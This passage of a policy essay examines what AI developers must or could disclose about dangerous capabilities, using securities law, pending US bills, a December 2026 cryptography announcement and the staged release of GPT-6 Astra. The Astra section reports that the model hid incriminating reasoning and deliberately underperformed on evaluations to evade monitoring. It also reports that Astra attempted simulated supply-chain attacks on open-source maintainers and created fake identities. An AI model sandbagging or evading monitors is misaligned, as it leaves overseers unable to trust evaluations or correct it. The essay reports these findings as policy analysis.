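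Silence alone is usually lawful. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements, over a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject. A developer could therefore keep quiet about a model's false alarms. But if it claimed the model had found thousands of serious flaws while knowing that most of the reports were wrong, it would be telling a half-truth.

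In January 2025, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, which sold voice software to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product removed the need for people to take orders. People had helped with the vast majority of orders. A developer could face a similar accusation if it claimed that a model had worked alone when its staff had done much of the work.

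The standard is stricter for a company that is going public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who bought the shares can sue the company over an important misstatement in its registration statement, the document that describes the offering, without proving that it meant to mislead them. Opinions, such as a belief that a model could reshape an industry, are harder to challenge, but they can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts that undercut their basis.

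These rules protect investors, so a hospital that wasted money because of an exaggerated warning would have no claim under them. The anti-fraud rule also generally does not require companies to correct rumours they did not start, even when the rumours move the share price. Rumours about encryption reportedly moved Anthropic's share price on 30 November. Stock exchanges may expect more of the companies they list.

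### The federal bills

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It grew out of a discussion draft they released after the Illinois legislature passed its own bill. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft, which would have restricted state laws for three years.

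The July bill would require more than SB 53 in several ways. It would cover help with cyber weapons as well as attacks that a model carries out alone. A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Developers would have to send the department the full version of any document they redact. Large developers would also undergo annual audits and publish the reports, with redactions, within 30 days.

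But the bill would give the public less information about a withheld model. If a developer deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it could send its transparency report only to the Commerce Department, and would not have to publish the report until it deployed the model without those obligations. In the example of the forty partners, the public might never see the report.

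The bill's ban on false statements is also weaker than California's. It covers only statements in the transparency report, and only if the developer knows they are inaccurate or misleading. A developer could therefore exaggerate a model's dangers in a blog post without breaking that rule. The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as targets. In a case like the April announcement, the public could end up with fewer rights than it has now.

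The bill Anthropic circulated in October would also require safety frameworks, transparency reports for new models and incident reports to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Independent evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The bill would override state rules on public risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

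Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, but mostly for reasons other than disclosure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found Anthropic's draft much weaker on the government's powers to write rules and to halt models in an emergency, but better on auditors' access to information. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects these comments. It calls the draft's transparency provisions stronger than the FRONTIER Act's, but relies on other people's reading of the text. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, objected that the draft was weaker than some state laws on internal use and reporting deadlines.

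Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the company wanted to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. But he still favoured a common federal standard for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Even the revised draft could therefore replace the parts of SB 53 that give the public the most information about a withheld model.

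Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November, she released an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in force, although the full text was not yet public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version, California could presumably keep its broader ban on false statements. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

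Of these bills, Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering a case like December's. Developers would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous capabilities, including any that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. Developers would have to report whether or not they had deployed the model, but the reports would go to officials, not the public.

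Congress had passed none of these bills by 6 December 2026. Any that do not become law before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

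## What should a developer disclose beyond what the law requires?

Apparently no law required OpenAI and Anthropic to make their announcement of 5 December 2026, so they largely chose what to tell the public about the cryptographic weaknesses. Critics think they owed the public more information. The main objection to disclosure is that it can cause harm. According to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, Axios described the difficulty as warning people without causing panic or helping those who want to misuse AI.

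### Grounds for a duty

One argument for disclosure is that people exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it. A patient whose medical records travel over an insecure connection can't avoid the danger without knowing it exists. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, holds a strong version of this view. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances* reports that he thinks science fiction has made it seem normal for governments to hide alarming news to prevent panic, and that he would rather officials told everyone what had happened.

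Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* argues for short, dated updates on what is known, what must stay confidential and what people should do. Its example is the asteroid 2024 YR4. On 18 February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 at 2.8%, and a week later, after more observations, it cut the figure to 0.001%.

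Publishing a weakness can help attackers, whereas publishing an asteroid forecast doesn't make the asteroid more dangerous. The patient therefore has an interest both in knowing about the danger and in keeping the details from attackers. These interests conflict less than they seem to, because the patient doesn't need the mathematics. A general warning is useful even to people who can't repair anything. For example, someone about to send a journalist a document that will stay dangerous for 20 years could deliver it by hand instead. The risk of panic is a weaker reason for silence, since the November rumours caused alarm while Anthropic said nothing.

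People who run computer systems have a further claim to disclosure because they can protect others if they know what to replace, how soon and in what order. An attacker can use some of the same information, so the case for disclosing it depends partly on who can act on it faster. When Dan Kaminsky announced the DNS flaw in 2008, defenders could install a patch the same day. Replacing a cryptographic scheme takes years, but an attacker with a capable AI model could start looking for the weakness on the day it was announced.

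The third ground applies to developers that ask for trust or a change in policy. A company that wants people to act on a claim should support it, and should provide more support when it asks for more. On 5 December the companies asked for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. That request needed little new evidence, because governments already recommended the move in response to quantum computers. A company that cited the same secret findings to argue for a licensing law that would burden its rivals would need much more evidence. If that evidence were too dangerous to publish, the company could show it to independent experts or ask for less.

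### What the critics and the companies want

Buterin would prefer researchers to publish their findings through an open scientific process. If a discovery is too dangerous for that, he wants them at least to identify the affected algorithms and explain the scale of the problem. He complained that selective briefings were turning cryptography into "a toxic social game" in which people try to move up the chain of leaks. According to thezvi, Buterin criticized the communications on the evening of 2 December. Three days later, the companies neither identified the algorithms nor explained the scale of the problem.

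His complaint about leaks is strong, because anyone who hears early can upgrade first or sell exposed assets to people who haven't heard. His fallback is harder to accept as a general rule, because the algorithm's name may be the most useful clue an attacker could get.

Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, a member of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, argued in an opinion article on 20 November that AI companies should open their most capable models to cryptographers at universities, with enough computing time for proper tests. Peikert also wanted the companies to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* quotes his argument that uncertainty "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and could lead people to abandon schemes that aren't vulnerable. Peikert is also chief scientific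 officer at the Algorand Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network, so he too works with systems that depend on which schemes are secure.

Reports of failed attacks can reveal a successful one that a company is keeping secret. Suppose a company tests ten well-known schemes, breaks one and publishes nine reports of failure. Anyone who knows which ten it tested can identify the broken one. Anthropic avoided this problem with the lattice papers by publishing the successful attack along with its account of what had resisted. A company withholding an attack could still report fully on schemes that are only candidates for future use. Those reports would help people decide which schemes to adopt and reveal little about which schemes in current use are broken.

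Academic access carries a similar risk, because a cryptographer with the same model might find the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies exempt vetted researchers, these safeguards will also hinder the people best able to check the companies' claims.

In a December 2026 essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The Block reported that Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, another member of the review group, thinks companies must test cryptography with their models so that they find weaknesses before adversaries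 do.

OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser in their joint statement and argued that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't settle how much to disclose. The companies can more easily justify keeping their methods secret, since someone with a comparable model could reuse a method on the same target or on others.

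The companies have a weaker case for withholding the discovery dates. An exact date might help a rival work out which version of a model made the discovery, and therefore how soon its own models could do the same. A date rounded to the nearest quarter would reveal much less but still let the public judge how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone.

### Did the lattice papers need any secrecy?

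The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought Anthropic should not have held back its main lattice paper at all. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he called the delay a failed attempt at responsible disclosure and blamed everyone who had kept the secret for causing unnecessary panic. Thezvi replied that people will always complain about warnings until something goes badly wrong.

The reply doesn't answer Glazer's complaint, which was about this paper. But the case for immediate publication is easier to make now that the experts' private review has found no practical attack.

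People can wait patiently for a disclosure only if they know that it is coming and roughly when. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Mallory Knodel wished that everyone had waited patiently for Anthropic's disclosure "instead of engaging in breathless commentary". To make that possible, Anthropic could have announced in mid-November that it had a theoretical result on lattices, that experts were checking it, and that it would publish or give an update by 30 November.

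### Staged disclosure and its limits

The usual model for releasing dangerous information in stages is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maintainers and gives them a deadline to fix it before publishing the details. Maintainers would have less reason to fix a flaw if they could keep it secret forever. In October 2026, for example, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network. Bitcoin Core's developers verified the bug and released patches before the public learned of it, according to Coin Insider.

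The same steps can work for a cryptographic scheme if someone is responsible for it and few people depend on it. Anthropic shared its attack on the HAWK signature scheme with the designers in June, then published it in July and notified the standards agency's public mailing list at the same time. Coin Insider reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from the standardisation process on 29 July, the day after publication. No production system needed changing, so withdrawing the scheme almost completely solved the problem.

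The process works much less well for an attack on a widely used scheme such as RSA. No single maintainer can repair the mathematics. Thousands of companies would have to replace the scheme in their own products, and a private warning to all of them would soon become public. A 90-day deadline would put pressure on all of them at once, though many could not meet it. Even after everyone had switched, publishing the attack could expose old messages that an adversary had recorded.

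A developer could replace the single deadline with conditions. It might promise to name the affected scheme once 95% of web traffic no longer relied on it, and to publish the method some years later. It could also promise to disclose earlier if somebody else published the weakness or began to exploit it, since secrecy would then mostly keep information from defenders. Meanwhile, it could report on fixed dates, even if it had little to add. Migration might stall at 80% and leave the secret in place indefinitely, so an independent group could also review every six months whether secrecy was still justified and explain its conclusion.

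### When does naming the target help?

The dispute between Buterin and the companies depends on how much naming the scheme would help attackers and how much it would speed up the scheme's replacement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the companies don't name the scheme, attackers have a 10% chance of finding a practical attack within three years, and half of all sensitive systems will still use the scheme by then. The expected share of systems exposed to an attack is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. If the companies name the scheme, organisations prioritise replacing it, and only 30% of systems still use it by then. Naming it then reduces the expected exposure as long as the attackers' chance stays below 0.05/0.30, or about 17%.

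How much that chance would rise depends on what attackers already suspect. A large intelligence agency could study both factoring and elliptic curves, so it would gain little from hearing which one was weak, while a small criminal group that could study only one would gain more. Any attacker would gain a great deal from learning that the flaw affected only one curve. Defenders would gain most from such details if they couldn't replace everything at once.

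If a developer published the size of the effect only when it was reassuring, readers would learn to treat silence as a sign of a serious weakness, much as an employer assumes the worst about students who hide their grades. To avoid this, the developer would need a fixed policy, such as always saying which of a few broad bands the cost of an attack falls into. OpenAI and Anthropic in effect gave one very broad band when they ruled out an immediate threat to the public.

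### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can disclose more as it widens access to a model. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached that conclusion only the night before and wanted to be transparent about a possible shift in capabilities. The company also paused work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

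The early warning was useful because OpenAI had published its definition of Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, the company built a new version of the test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not describe these two publicly because it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers.

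OpenAI released the model two days later but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access to those abilities later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

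A staged release gives outsiders more evidence at each step, because more people can run their own tests. But most of Astra's users could not check its most alarming results, because OpenAI had obtained the published exploit scores with Daybreak Blue access, which those users lacked. They could check the model's general ability and how often the safeguards interrupted them.

An outside company, Irregular, did test the stronger abilities. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. Irregular described several new vulnerabilities only in general terms because they might still be present in systems people were using.

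Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But OpenAI reported that, in tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Both accounts may be right, because the targets, the help from experts and the meaning of "hardened" may have differed. For example, Irregular ran its browser test with the sandbox switched off. OpenAI should still have explained the difference, because the Critical rating depends on success against well-defended systems.

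OpenAI did publish some unfavourable findings. Its *Safety overview* (2026) warned that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, which makes a low score less reassuring.

The security company Socket objected that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent tests in which Astra had attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. Socket acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had published these tests in the system card, but someone who read only the announcement would have formed too favourable a view of the model's behaviour. A developer that announces its best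 results should include the worst ones in the same announcement.

OpenAI kept a dated list of changes to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 9 September it added a warning that the lack of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in every setting, and on 22 September it corrected figures from a misconfigured health test. Such a list takes little work and lets readers see which claims have changed since they first read them.

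Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work. The company also warned that its safeguards could interrupt tasks unrelated to security, but in its post of 1 September it did not estimate how often. It also gave no date or test for widening access to the strongest abilities, so outsiders could see that the release had stages but couldn't tell what would trigger the next one.

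### What could a developer disclose?

The table lists facts that a developer could include in an announcement. The hazards are judgements about a typical case and can differ depending on the finding.

| Item | Value to outsiders | Hazard | Where positions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of capability | Shows what kind of harm to prepare for | Low, though it tells rivals what is possible | Little disagreement |
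| Affected system and size of the effect | Lets defenders set priorities | High until most people can install a remedy | **Disputed:** Buterin wants both; OpenAI and Anthropic withheld both in December |
| Comparison with earlier models | Shows whether attackers may already have the ability | Low for test scores; higher if a public model could repeat a secret finding | OpenAI gave one for Astra; neither company did in December |
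| Error rates | Show how far to trust unchecked findings | Very low | Critics asked for them in April; companies publish some |
| Failures | Show a model's limits and which systems resisted it | Low, unless gaps in the list reveal a secret success | **Disputed:** Peikert wants failed attacks published; companies report them selectively |
| Human help | Shows how much skill an attacker would need | Moderate if the work was easy to repeat | Anthropic described it in July; both companies withheld it in December |
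| Who has checked | Shows how far a claim rests on the developer's word | Very low | **Disputed:** Peikert wants academics to run tests; companies mostly choose the checkers |
| Who has access | Shows who can protect themselves first | Low for numbers; higher for names, which tell thieves whom to target | **Disputed:** Buterin objects to insiders' advantages; companies restrict access for security |
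| Conditions for release | Let outsiders hold the developer to its plan | Low, though a precise test may invite gaming | Little open disagreement, but companies often leave them vague |
| Date of next report | Tells people how long to wait | Very low | Eurasia Review's article calls for regular updates; the companies gave no date in December |

A developer can almost always disclose the items that pose very little hazard, and it should have to explain why it left any of them out. For more hazardous items, it could publish a less precise version, such as the number of organisations with access instead of their names, and let an independent group see the withheld details.

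### Applying the table to the statement of 5 December

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the type of finding (mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use) and the remedy, but withheld the name of the affected scheme. They had good reason to withhold it if naming the scheme would help attackers more than defenders. Outsiders can't check that judgement, so it matters who else took part in it. The companies wrote that they had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose, but did not mention consulting any independent cryptographers.

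The companies also did not name anyone who had checked the mathematics. Britain's cybersecurity agency had called the discovery valid two days earlier, but readers had to learn that from press reports. Independent checking is especially important for AI-generated results because models can now produce them faster than people can verify them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post about the July attacks, calls verifiability "the bottleneck". The companies could have stated how many outside experts had examined each weakness and whether they had reproduced the work or only read a summary.

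The companies gave no error rates. They could have reported how many apparent breaks their models produced and how many survived checking, without naming the schemes involved. If only two of 200 apparent breaks had been real, readers would know that an attacker with a similar model would also need expert help to identify the real ones. The companies' only statement about failures was that the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They did not describe how extensively they had used their models to try to break those standards, which is what someone about to adopt them would most like to know.

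Deciding what to disclose about human help is harder. In July Anthropic gave a detailed account of the help its model received in attacking a weakened version of the AES cipher. The model at first refused the task on the grounds that further improvement was impossible, and it made progress only after a researcher urged it to look for "genuinely novel ideas". Over the next three days it received only three more substantive prompts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The model therefore did most of the technical work, but the researcher's persistence also mattered. A similar account in December might have encouraged attackers by showing that a few simple prompts were enough. The companies could reasonably delay that account, but they should have committed to publishing it later.

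The same caution applies to comparing the withheld model with earlier ones. If publicly available models can also find the weaknesses, the danger is more urgent, but announcing that they can would encourage people to try. The companies could give the comparison to the government and independent reviewers first.

The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but did not say how many people had seen them or whether any customers had received an early warning. They set no conditions for releasing more and no date for another report. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so they could have promised an update by 30 June 2027, or sooner if anyone else published the weaknesses or used them in an attack.
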